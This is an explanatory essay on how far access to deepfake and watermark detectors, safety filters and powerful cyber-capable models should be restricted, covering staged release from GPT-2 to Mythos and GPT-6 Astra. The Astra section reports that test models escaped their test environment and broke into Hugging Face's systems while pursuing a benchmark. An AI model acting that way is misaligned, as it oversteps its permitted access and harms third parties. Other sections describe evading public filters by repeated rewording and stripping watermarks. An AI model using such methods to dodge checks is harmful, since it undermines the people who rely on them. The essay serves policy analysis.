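The researchers rank six uses of a detector by how much each exposes it. The safest is for a few forensic experts to examine a single video that could change the lives of millions. Exposure increases when journalists and police check a suspicious file, then when investigators check many files from one campaign, then when platforms check only the posts users have reported. It is higher still when a platform checks every upload, and highest when the detector is on a public website. Exposure also depends on what the operator does with the verdicts. If a platform only counts the fakes it finds, without removing or labelling any, uploaders learn nothing about the detector's verdicts.

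Restricting access to detectors does little against an intelligence service, which can steal a detector or train its own. Leibowicz and colleagues expect it to work better against amateurs. In their hypothetical example, a researcher trains a generator to evade every public detector. A student who wants to make funny videos adds the generator to a free editing program, and a propagandist and a school bully then use the program to evade detectors they could not have attacked on their own. If the detectors had been private, the researcher would have had nothing to train the generator against.

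Leibowicz and colleagues propose giving the strongest detectors to a small number of trusted organisations. Other users would get weaker ones through a monitored service that limits queries. Civil society groups would vet these users, and a group that vetted carelessly could lose its own access. For example, a reporter might first check a video with the weaker detector. If the video could do serious harm, the group that vetted the reporter would pass it to someone with a stronger detector, and the reporter would get an answer without access to that detector.

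This arrangement works best if the detectors differ in more than strength. In Neekhara and colleagues' tests, attacks transferred most often between two detectors with the same network design. A forger who obtained a cut-down copy of the best detector could therefore use it as a good surrogate. Giving the weaker detector a different design and different training data would reduce this risk, but someone would have to pay to develop and maintain both.

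Leibowicz and colleagues also warn that sharing too little would mean fewer people work on detection and most defenders fall behind the generators. They conclude that no single approach is best.

### Detectors that fail without an attack

Restricting access to a detector is worthwhile only if the detector works on the material that people need to check. The results of Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, a 2020 contest with $1,000,000 in prizes, were discouraging. Competitors trained their detectors on videos that Facebook had filmed and altered, and the organisers tested them on videos from real users. Leibowicz and colleagues compare two of the entries.

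| Entry | Accuracy on Facebook's videos | Rank | Accuracy on users' videos | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor 1 | about 83% | 1 | about 57% | 905 |
| Competitor 2 | about 82% | 4 | about 65% | 1 |

A newsroom that chose the detector with the best score on Facebook's videos would have picked the entry that came 905th on the users' videos, where it was only seven percentage points better than guessing.

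An accuracy of 65% is even less useful when fakes are rare. Suppose that the detector is right 65% of the time on both fake and real videos, and that a share π of the videos are fake. The share of its warnings that are correct is then

0.65π / (0.65π + 0.35(1 − π)).

If half of an investigator's files are fake, 65% of the detector's warnings are correct. If one file in 100 is fake, fewer than 2% of the warnings are correct. Leibowicz and colleagues estimated that a platform has millions of real videos for every synthetic one. If one video in a million were fake, about one warning in 540,000 would be correct. Even a detector that was right 99.9% of the time would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each fake it caught. Synthetic videos are much more common now than in 2020, so a platform's warnings would be more reliable today, but still less reliable than warnings to an investigator who already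 has a reason to suspect a particular file.

These errors most likely occurred because users' videos differed from the training videos, so fixing them requires better data. Keeping the detector private would not prevent them. A developer should test a detector on the kind of material its users will check before deciding how much to restrict access to it. If it performs little better than guessing, it is of little use to honest users, and forgers would gain almost nothing from a copy.

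### Who loses access first

Vetting tends to favour people who already have contacts at large institutions. Stray, Ovadya and colleagues (2021) report on a workshop with about 50 organisations in *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology*. They point out that technology companies generally create detectors while civil society groups use them, which gives the companies power over the groups and richer countries power over poorer ones. The companies keep many of their tools private, and the publicly available ones are easier to evade. Marginalised groups often have neither forensic training nor contacts who could help.

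WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, discussed the dilemma with focus groups in early 2021, together with the Partnership on AI, the non-profit where Leibowicz works. Each group had 12 to 15 participants, including journalists, fact-checkers and activists, from Brazil or sub-Saharan Africa. The organisers suggested controlled access through an intermediary as the default. Many participants leaned towards this but also wanted open tools for people whom intermediaries would overlook. They warned that the public might not trust a country's dominant news companies, and that an intermediary might have ties to government or business.

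Leibowicz and colleagues accept that restrictions could protect detectors in wealthy countries while leaving poorer ones with little access, especially if nobody pays for the vetting. They mention a possible reply, that this is still better than useless detectors everywhere. Stray and colleagues describe a third option, "detection on demand", in which a group without access sends a file to an ally with access. Checking one file this way hardly exposes the detector, but it is difficult to find and pay enough people to answer the requests, including people who speak the right languages.

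In March 2021 a video appeared in Myanmar in which a detained politician described giving gold and cash to Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader whom the military had overthrown. His face and voice seemed distorted, and many people suspected a deepfake. Some ran the video through an online detector, which gave a more than 90% certainty that it was fake. WITNESS thinks it probably wasn't a deepfake. The people who ran the test did not know how such tools work or when they fail, and they had no expert to ask.

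WITNESS concluded that open tools without support are "more dangerous than useful". It wants a standing group of forensic experts to take urgent cases, including those where someone dismisses real footage as fake. WITNESS calls the advantage deepfakes give such people the liar's dividend. Even a strong detector gives only limited help against it, because failing to find signs of synthesis does not prove that a video is real.

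Withholding reliable detectors from the public will not stop people from checking pictures. They tend to use whatever tools they have, which may be worse. The Star's *AI's blind spot* (2025) describes how Filipinos asked a chatbot about a viral photograph of a lawmaker in a corruption scandal. The chatbot failed to identify the picture as fake, although it had generated the picture itself.

### Watermark detectors open to the public

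Since 2025, several large AI companies have opened access to detectors that look for watermarks instead of accidental traces of synthesis. A watermark is an invisible signal that the company's generator deliberately adds to a picture. Leibowicz and colleagues recommended watermarks because a deliberate signal is far easier to find. They expected watermarks to work against people who rely on ordinary apps but not against an intelligence service, which could use a generator that doesn't add them.

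Google at first let only selected people check for its watermark, SynthID. Journalists, media professionals and researchers could join a waitlist, according to *SynthID Detector*, Google's May 2025 announcement of the detection tool. *SynthID-Image* (2025), a technical account of the version for pictures, explains that the relevant threats depend on what attackers can find out about the system.

Google DeepMind's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* limited access to working journalists and verification professionals with an email address from a news or verification organisation. Freelancers could state their status on the form but still needed such an address. Google warned that it might be unable to support institutions in some countries for legal reasons. These rules would have excluded many of the community leaders whom WITNESS wanted to help.

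Google then widened access in steps. From November 2025, anyone could upload a picture to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI had generated or edited it, according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. In May 2026, organisations could register for early access to a version that connects to their own software, according to InfoQ (2026). On 7 October 2026, Google opened the full detector to the public. Engadget's *Google's AI detection website is now available* reports that it is free to anyone with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. It checks images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao.

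OpenAI similarly opened a public checking tool in May 2026, after a research preview of an image classifier in 2024, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The tool checks for SynthID and for Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's origin that is attached to the file. Developers can also build the tool into their own programs as a service. OpenAI's *Content provenance* explains that this service reports whether it has detected each signal, and gives no confidence score that an attacker could use as a guide. OpenAI strictly limits queries to prevent misuse, and tells users not to remove or evade a watermark by querying repeatedly.

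OpenAI gives everyone some access and vets organisations that apply for higher limits. It considers requests from newsrooms, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators, but currently excludes commercial fraud prevention.

The Decoder reports that Meta released a watermark called Video Seal as open source, including the model and training code. Engadget's *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video* reports that Content Seal, the watermark in pictures from Meta's Muse Image generator, is proprietary, though the public can use a preview of its detector. Someone with a watermark detector's weights could calculate a small change that hides the watermark, or one that makes a genuine photograph seem to carry it. Even without Content Seal's weights, an attacker may find Meta's open versions useful as surrogates if Content Seal resembles them.

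The EBU, the association of public broadcasters, compared these tools with a more tightly restricted one from Nvidia (EBU 2026). Nvidia's detector looks for traces that many video generators leave, so it does not depend on a watermark. It is intended for broadcasters, news agencies and moderators, and the public gets only a demonstration. The table shows who had access in autumn 2026.

| Detector | What it looks for | Who can use it |
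|---|---|---|
| Google SynthID Detector | SynthID in images, video and audio | Anyone with an account |
| OpenAI's checking tool | SynthID or Content Credentials in images, audio and PDF files | Anyone, with higher limits for approved organisations |
| OpenAI's text detector | A watermark in text | Approved research institutions |
| Meta's checking tool | Content Seal in pictures from Muse Image | Anyone, as a preview |
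| Nvidia Synthetic Video Detector | Traces of synthesis in video | News and moderation companies; the public can try a demonstration |

The companies made some of these choices under legal pressure. Leibowicz and colleagues doubted in 2021 that governments could dictate who gets a detector, because earlier attempts to restrict strong cryptography had failed. Governments have since begun to require wider access. The Bridge Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches Free Tool to Detect AI-Generated Images Amid Deepfake Rise* linked OpenAI's tool to transparency laws due to take effect in the EU and California on 2 August 2026. Later that month, the news site Indicator reported that the law now required generator companies to offer detection tools, but that seven of the companies it examined seemed to have no public tool. Of the companies with a public tool, only one had a detector that recognised every test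 picture from its own generator.

### A text watermark with a secret key

OpenAI restricts access to its text detector more tightly. It now watermarks ChatGPT's text in the EU with a method called textGrain, which alters the model's random choice of words.

A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose that the model is equally likely to write "quick" or "fast". The system prepares two altered versions of these odds, one 80–20 in favour of "quick" and the other 80–20 in favour of "fast". A secret key determines which version it uses at each point in the text. The two versions average out to the original odds, so readers should notice nothing. Someone with the key can count how often the text contains the favoured word. Over n such choices, the expected count is

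0.8n with the watermark and 0.5n without it.

In 100 choices, ordinary text has about 50 favoured words, give or take 5, so a count of 80 is strong evidence of the watermark. Short passages are hard to check because ordinary text has 8 or more favoured words in 10 choices about one time in 18. If somebody rewrites half of a long passage, the expected count in 100 choices falls from 80 to 65, which is still unusual but less conclusive.

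OpenAI tested the watermark detector in the 24 official EU languages, setting it to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake. It caught 69.0% of marked texts in Spanish, the best result, and 42.2% in Romanian, the worst. OpenAI can strengthen the watermark for languages where detection is weaker. Otherwise, even if everyone had access to the detector, it would work less well in some countries than in others.

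OpenAI plans to publish textGrain as open-source software. This is reasonable because, as Kerckhoffs recommended, the secret is a key that is separate from the method and can be replaced for future text. However, old text would keep the old pattern, so a leaked key would compromise everything OpenAI had already marked with it. Opening access to the detector carries a different risk, because a student could query it and keep rewording an essay until the watermark disappeared, even without the key.

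### Evasion of the public tools

The best-documented failure of a public watermark detector so far came from cropping, without any attacker. According to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes*, Meta's tool recognised all 40 pictures that Reuters generated with Muse Image, but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to about a third or a half of their size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal. Other watermarks have similar weaknesses. *Pixel Seal* (2025), which describes another Meta watermark, notes that developers often struggle to make a mark both robust and truly invisible.

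The EBU found that SynthID's detector missed a generated picture when someone photographed it on a screen. People have also published tools that they claim can remove SynthID's watermark. *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* (Weatherbed, 2026) reports that one developer claimed to have worked out how to strip the watermark from pictures and insert it into others, but Google denied this.

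None of this shows that wider access caused the evasion. Anyone who can generate watermarked pictures can study them without a detector, for instance by averaging many of them to find a repeated pattern. Access to the detector lets a forger check whether a removal tool has worked. This takes only one query per picture, so any rate limit strict enough to prevent it would also shut out honest users.

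Google's Pushmeet Kohli said the company designed SynthID expecting people to attack any widely used detector (Tech Newsday, *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID*). That expectation is right, but outsiders cannot judge how well the design withstands attacks without testing it thoroughly themselves.

A public detector also lets people with no technical skill discredit real pictures. Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public* points out that the detector reports whether Google's AI "made or edited" a file, so a retouched photograph and an invented scene may get the same label. An official could have Google's AI brighten the background of an embarrassing photograph, circulate the edited copy, and then cite the detector's result as proof that the picture is fake. Journalists who had the original could refute this, but most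 viewers would not have it.

Replacing a broken watermark is harder than replacing a classifier, which its operator can retrain and run again on old pictures. Google has marked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, according to The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector*. Google could use a new watermark for future content, but copies already in circulation would keep the old one.

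### Hash matching of child abuse images

Platforms find known images of child sexual abuse by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints like those Apple's NeuralHash computed. The best-known system is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with Hany Farid in 2009. Microsoft lets approved organisations use it for free but does not publish the algorithm. Child-protection organisations, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States, give platforms lists of hashes of known images.

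The algorithm and the list pose different risks. As with NeuralHash, anyone who has the algorithm can alter a known picture until it no longer matches. From the list, they could learn which pictures the authorities already know about, and therefore which others they could share unaltered.

PhotoDNA was kept confidential, but Facebook published a comparable image-hashing algorithm, PDQ, in 2019 for other companies and non-profits to use. In 2023 Jonathan Prokos and other researchers attacked both. They could alter a picture so that it matched the hash of an unrelated one, which could be used to cast suspicion on innocent people. They also studied how to avoid detection. Confidentiality did not stop the researchers from attacking PhotoDNA, though it may have delayed less skilled attackers.

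Both algorithms are hard to replace once platforms depend on them. A new algorithm needs a new list of hashes, which most platforms cannot compute because they hold only the old hashes and may not keep the pictures. An organisation that lawfully holds the originals has to hash them again, and every platform then has to switch. Vetting the users of PhotoDNA is therefore reasonable, even though a skilled attacker may get around the restriction. Vetting also does little harm to the public, because a platform can match uploads on its own servers without giving users the software.

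### Malware and machine-written text

Security companies often publish tools that could also help attackers. Endgame, which later became part of Elastic, released EMBER, a dataset for training malware detectors, with a trained classifier. In Elastic's *Why we release our security research*, written in early 2019, Endgame's researchers admit that giving the "source code" of a modern malware classifier to an attacker can certainly help the attacker. They decided that educating researchers and defenders mattered more. Public models let defenders learn where such classifiers fail and let other researchers check that a reported result does not come from overtraining or selecting favourable cases.

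Endgame also published an attack program that learned by trial and error how to alter malicious software so that a classifier would judge it harmless. The researchers released it with the best defence they knew. They had aimed it at a model that resembled commercial products but copied none, and they argued that criminals had much easier ways to get past a company's defences. They advised others to include people with no stake in publication when discussing a release, and to warn affected companies well in advance.

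The defence is plausible for EMBER because Endgame released it as a research benchmark. An attacker who beats it still has to find out whether the attack works on the products that protect real computers, which may use several kinds of detection. However, Endgame gave no measurements of how well such attacks transferred. The argument that attackers have easier methods also weakens as companies block those methods. Endgame's researchers were more cautious about models that can fool people with text or pictures, which they thought might need review before release because developers cannot patch human perception.

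OpenAI made a similar choice in November 2019, when it published a detector along with the largest version of its language model GPT-2. The company had trained another language model, RoBERTa, to distinguish GPT-2's output from the web pages GPT-2 was trained on. The detector caught about 95% of the text from the largest version, which OpenAI said was not accurate enough to rely on without other evidence. OpenAI conceded that publishing the detector would help people evade it, but hoped it would also help researchers study detection.

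Keeping this detector private would probably have achieved little. GPT-2 and RoBERTa were both public, so an attacker could have generated examples and trained a similar detector. But publication may have made attacks on other detectors easier. Meng and colleagues later used RoBERTa to copy two commercial detectors, and a RoBERTa model already trained for detection would be a natural starting point for such work. OpenAI also found that text from larger models was harder to classify, and expected the problem to grow. A downloaded detector becomes outdated as new language models appear, unless its users replace it.

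### Open and closed safety filters

Developers of language models differ on whether to publish their safety classifiers, the filters that check users' requests and a model's answers for harmful content. Meta has published the weights of Llama Guard, Google those of ShieldGemma, and OpenAI those of gpt-oss-safeguard. Anthropic has described how it trains the "constitutional classifiers" that protect its Claude models, but has not published the classifiers themselves. OpenAI also offers a hosted moderation service, which lets other developers screen text without receiving the underlying model.

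Public filters are most useful to small companies that run open-weight models and cannot afford to train their own filter. An attacker can download the same filter and test different wordings of a harmful request until one passes. A company can make this harder by retraining the filter on its own examples or adding a private filter. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the company writes the policy that the filter applies and can change it without retraining. Attackers who don't know the policy have to guess it, but they may guess well because policies against the same harm tend to be similar.

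A provider that hosts its own model has less reason to publish its filter. It can install a new version for everyone at once, and its customers don't need to run the filter themselves. Keeping the filter private prevents outsiders from examining the exact filter, though Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that generous query access would make up for much of this.

### Why some detectors are more open than others

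Many of these differences depend on who operates the detector. A platform that checks its own uploads, or a company that filters its own model's answers, can keep the detector on its servers because no one else needs to run it. A fact-checker has to examine pictures from anywhere, including platforms that do no checking, and so needs either a copy of the detector or access to it through a service.

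The time needed to replace a detector also matters, but the appropriate precautions differ for weights and for queries. SynthID would be very hard to replace, but Google was able to open its detector to the public because it offers only queries and can still add limits or close accounts. Publishing the detector's weights would be much riskier. OpenAI could publish the GPT-2 detector more safely because few people relied on it and anyone could train another.

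Public need is a strong reason to open a detector to everyone, but companies do not apply it consistently. Teachers and editors could use a text detector, yet OpenAI restricts its own to research institutions while letting anyone check pictures. One justification is that a writer can easily keep rewording a text to avoid detection, and that a false accusation can seriously harm a student. These concerns also apply to pictures to some extent, so they are better reasons to limit use and word results carefully than to exclude everyone outside research.

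A developer can meet most of the need for a detector that looks for traces of synthesis by offering it as a hosted service, with modest usage limits for the public and higher ones for vetted users. People who fall outside the vetting rules also need someone who can examine difficult files for them. If that work is not funded, the detector will mainly serve the organisations that were already best able to check a picture.

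## Staged release and gated access

Google opened its SynthID detector over 17 months, first to journalists on a waitlist and eventually to anyone with an account. Opening a model gradually like this is called a staged release. The developer chooses an initial level of access, waits, and gathers evidence about how people use the model or could use it. The developer then decides whether to widen access, keep it the same or withdraw it, and repeats the process after each widening.

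Developers can widen access in stages by publishing larger versions of a model, admitting more users or switching on more functions. *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively suggests launching a hosted model without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding, the software that lets a model carry out long tasks with tools. Alternatively, the developer could offer these functions only to trusted users, or to a small enough number of others to monitor closely. The wait between stages has to be long enough for research on possible harms, which *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

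A developer can withdraw a hosted model at any stage of release, but not once an outsider, even an approved researcher, has downloaded the weights. The developer should therefore gather evidence about misuse before allowing any downloads, because later evidence can only inform decisions about other models.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version, without the training code or data. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use the full model for misleading news, impersonation, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months.

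OpenAI adopted staged release only in May, when it published the next larger version and gave the two largest to partners in AI and security research. The table lists each version's credibility score from a Cornell University survey and the date OpenAI published its weights.

| Date in 2019 | Number of weights | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Not given |
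| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

For the May decision, OpenAI considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each model size, how soon others would replicate the models, what uses it had seen and the demand for beneficial ones. It believed many groups could already train a model like the 355-million-parameter version. It did not set a level of risk at which it would stop releasing larger models.

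By August, four universities and institutes were studying the two largest versions of GPT-2. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors still worked after the model had further training. In an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so readers would probably have found unselected text less credible. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious. The Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and showed that it could then produce propaganda for four ideologies, though this did not show that any extremist group was doing so.

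The later Cornell survey pointed towards release. The full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the 774-million version, and OpenAI wrote that this small increase made it more inclined to publish. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's longer account, describes a survey with 200 respondents per model and no statistically significant difference between the two largest. But a survey of this size could easily miss a real difference. If respondents' scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, which is an assumption, the standard error of the difference would be

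2 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.2.

The margin of error is about twice that, so the true increase could have been anywhere from zero to nearly 0.6 points. The top of that range is almost as large as the 0.65-point difference between the 355-million and 774-million versions.

### Replication and the missing misuse

OpenAI knew from the start that others could rebuild GPT-2. It hoped to limit who did so first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Some developers of similar models, including Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, had also adopted staged release.

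Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models before, chose to publish a 1.5-billion-weight copy of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost of training it at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. The copy did about as well as the original on most of their tests. They argued that large language models were the best tool for detecting generated text, so publishing one would help defenders. They also had to rebuild the training data, and Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that their version of the data still had close to 500,000 downloads a month.

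Another programmer tried to replicate GPT-2 with at least as much hardware as OpenAI used, but his model was much worse at predicting text. On one standard test, it was as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 44 equally likely words, compared with 19 for GPT-2. Replication later became cheaper. Willison (2024) describes code that trains the smallest version of GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20.

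When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

Critics had doubted the danger from the beginning. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) discusses the accusation by some that OpenAI was seeking publicity. EFF, a digital-rights organisation, objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up, whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold it, arguing that fake media was easier to make than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth.

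The outcome doesn't settle this dispute, because there would have been little misuse whether the delay prevented it by giving people time to prepare or OpenAI had overstated the danger. Misuse of generated text is also hard to spot. If observers had a 20% chance of noticing serious misuse, they would see nothing 80% of the time when it occurred and 100% of the time when it didn't, so seeing nothing would shift even odds only to 5 to 4 against misuse.

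The Brown students' copy is a little more evidence for the critics' view. It was public for about two months before OpenAI released the original, and OpenAI still found no misuse, though far fewer people knew about the copy. Looking back on OpenAI's announcement five years later, Jack Clark, who helped write it, warned against using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present (quoted in Willison, 2024).

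### The image generators of 2022

Three developers of image generators made different choices about public access in 2022. OpenAI staged the release of DALL-E 2 by admitting more users to a hosted service. Google described Imagen in a paper in May but published neither the code nor a demonstration, citing the risk of misuse and the pornography, slurs and stereotypes in the model's web training data. Stability AI planned to test Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and then publish its weights.

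OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to a few hundred selected people in April. In May, after these users had made 3 million pictures, OpenAI reported that its automatic checks had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those downloaded or shared. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged pictures as violations, and OpenAI closed the accounts responsible. It then admitted up to 1,000 more people a week, invited a million from its waitlist in July and dropped the waitlist in September.

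The flagging rate gave OpenAI direct evidence of how people used the model. OpenAI never had such evidence for GPT-2, which people ran on their own computers. The rate was probably lower than it would have been among the general public, because OpenAI had chosen the first users and they knew it was monitoring them. The rate also excluded any harmful pictures that the checks missed.

According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, someone leaked Stable Diffusion's weights 12 days after its hosted test began, before Stability AI officially released them. The official release came on 22 August, when DALL-E 2 still had a waitlist. From then on, Google's restrictions still kept people from misusing Imagen, but they could use another image generator for the same purpose.

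The case of Stable Diffusion later showed that withdrawing a model after publication achieves little. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse images in the dataset its training images came from. They recommended that websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion unless those models had safeguards. Runway, which had published version 1.5, deleted it from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other users had copies and put one back on the site.

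### Gated downloads in vision and medicine

Many developers of recent vision models offer weights only to people who apply for them, though the conditions of access differ considerably. Four examples are DINOv3, Meta's general-purpose vision backbone; UNI, the Harvard Mahmood Lab's backbone for microscope slides of tissue; MedGemma, Google's model for medical text and images; and PhysioNet, a research archive that distributes hospital records, including chest X-rays. PhysioNet asks people to share any models they train on its restricted data through the archive under the same conditions.

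| Model | What applicants provide | What the terms forbid | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Name, date of birth, country and affiliation | Military, nuclear, espionage and weapons uses | Meta |
| UNI | An institutional email address and a statement that the use is academic research | Commercial use, sharing copies, trying to identify patients | The laboratory |
| MedGemma | Acceptance of Google's terms | Clinical use without any authorisation that regulators require | Nobody; approval is automatic |
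| Models trained on PhysioNet's restricted data | Proof of identity, a reference, a certificate in research ethics and a signed agreement | Sharing copies, trying to identify patients | PhysioNet's staff |

PhysioNet has the strictest access requirements because a model trained on hospital records may reveal something about the patients. A reference and a certificate are reasonable evidence that an applicant does research and knows the rules, whereas an institutional address shows only where the applicant works or studies.

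The licences also differ on redistribution. Meta lets recipients of DINOv3 pass on copies under the same terms, so it knows who received the first copies but not who has the model now. The Mahmood Lab requires each user to register, including colleagues in the same organisation, and can refuse further models to someone who breaks this rule, if it finds out. Terms like these discourage misuse by universities and companies, which can lose access or be sued, but they don't deter an anonymous forger who finds a copy.

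### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. Researchers at universities, public bodies, charities and companies could apply for the weights, and Meta considered each application individually. The licence allowed only non-commercial research. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and people began sharing them through BitTorrent, which lets users download files from one another.

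Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it couldn't remove those on private computers. By mid-March, hobbyists had the smallest model running on laptops. Meta defended its approach as a balance between responsibility and openness. In July it released the next generation, Llama 2, for research and most commercial uses.

Gated access becomes less secure with each person admitted. If each recipient has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking the weights, deliberately or through poor security, the chance of at least one leak is 1% with ten recipients and 95% with 3,000. Some recipients are more careful than others, so vetting can help by excluding the careless ones. The calculation still suggests why a small programme may prevent leaks when a large one fails. OpenAI's partners had the full GPT-2 for months without any known leak.

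A leak also prevents the developer from deciding, at the end of a stage, whether to release the model more widely. The first researchers given access to LLaMA might have helped Meta learn whether it was safe to publish, but the weights leaked before they had time to do much research. A developer planning a gated download should therefore consider in advance whether it could accept full publication, because the weights may leak.

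### Mythos and Fable

Developers of the most capable language models of 2026 have avoided this risk by vetting people for access to a hosted service instead of a download. Anthropic offers its Fable models to the public with safeguards that block most cybersecurity work, and restricts access to Mythos, the family with its strongest cyber capabilities. In April 2026, it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

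Anthropic expanded the programme in June to roughly 200 organisations, after partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Tolomia's (2026) *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that the new members are in 15 countries. Anthropic did not open the model to everyone, writing in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it had not yet developed sufficiently robust safeguards and knew of no other developer that had.

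Access to Mythos has also been interrupted. Moon (2026) reports in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that Anthropic restored access to selected organisations later in June, after getting the US government's permission. No government could have interrupted the use of LLaMA in this way.

In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its security product and announced plans for wider access in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. On 6 October it merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for vetted security teams. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, each with access to Mythos 5.1 and Anthropic's other leading models. *Real time cyber safeguards* has since added Mythos 5.2 to the list of models.

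Before the change, Anthropic tested one of these models, Claude Opus 5.5, by having it attempt ten simulated multi-stage attacks. The model tried each attack five times under each tier's safeguards. The table combines the results with the admission rules reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

| Access | Who can have it | Permitted work | Attacks completed in 50 attempts |
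|---|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone | Reviewing code and repairing known flaws | 0; all blocked at the first prompt |
| Defense | Security teams, and individuals who have reported flaws before | Also investigating incidents and analysing malware | 4; the other 46 blocked at some point |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Also authorised attacks on systems they may test | 34; none blocked |
| Specialized | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | The widest range, with the fewest blocks | About the same as Red Team |

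The test supports the claim that the safeguards restrict ordinary users. It is less reassuring about the Defense tier, because every attempt that escaped the blocks succeeded. The number of attempts that would escape is also uncertain. With five attempts at each challenge, all four successes could have come from a single challenge that the safeguards failed to recognise.

The safeguards made no measurable difference on these challenges for the Red Team tier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives a success rate of 68% for that tier and 67.6% with no safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some actions in the tier, such as deploying ransomware, but otherwise relies on admitting the right organisations and noticing misuse.

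The programme normally requires Anthropic to keep records of what users do so that it can detect misuse. Organisations already approved to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 without data retention are temporarily exempt. They may have good reasons to keep their security work private, but the exemption weakens one of the main advantages of a hosted model, which is that the provider can monitor its use.

### Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

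A model can do harm before any outsider has access to it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model with reduced refusals when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for solutions to a security benchmark. A staged release therefore needs access controls from its earliest stage, the developer's own testing.

In August, OpenAI divided Daybreak, its programme for security professionals, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models for defensive work, while Daybreak Red offers models trained for security research, including research on how attackers could exploit a flaw. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, requires secure accounts and legal attestations, and monitors use.

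Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that Daybreak Blue removes the cyber guardrails that OpenAI places around GPT-5.6 Sol. In an OpenAI test, Sol completed 2% of advanced requests through Blue, compared with 1.5% under its standard safeguards. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new model for Daybreak Red, completed 95%. The small difference between Sol's two results suggests that most of its refusals came from its training rather than those guardrails. A developer can therefore grant "less restricted" access that changes little for the most sensitive work.

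GPT-6 Astra took longer to reach users. In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra could attack well-protected systems without human guidance, and paused work that did not meet its new security requirements. It began the release in September with a limited group of Daybreak organisations, as TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* describes. Only a small group of testers got the full cyber capabilities. Paying ChatGPT customers were due to get a version that refused advanced cyber requests. It did not arrive as promised, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "messy rollout".

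On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a more specialised model, trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits a researcher sets. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that the training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. A limited number of Daybreak Red customers got the model first, with stricter identity checks and more monitoring.

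Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. How serious this is depends on how far those models lag behind the hosted ones, and if the gap is small, the restrictions mostly burden people who follow the rules.

### The evidence for widening access

The two companies cited different kinds of evidence as they widened access.

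| Date in 2026 | Widening | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| June | Mythos Preview, from about 50 to about 200 organisations | More than 10,000 serious flaws found by partners |
| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber for Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals, and hundreds of flaws found in real software |
| September | Astra for Daybreak organisations, with wider access to follow | Stronger security controls |
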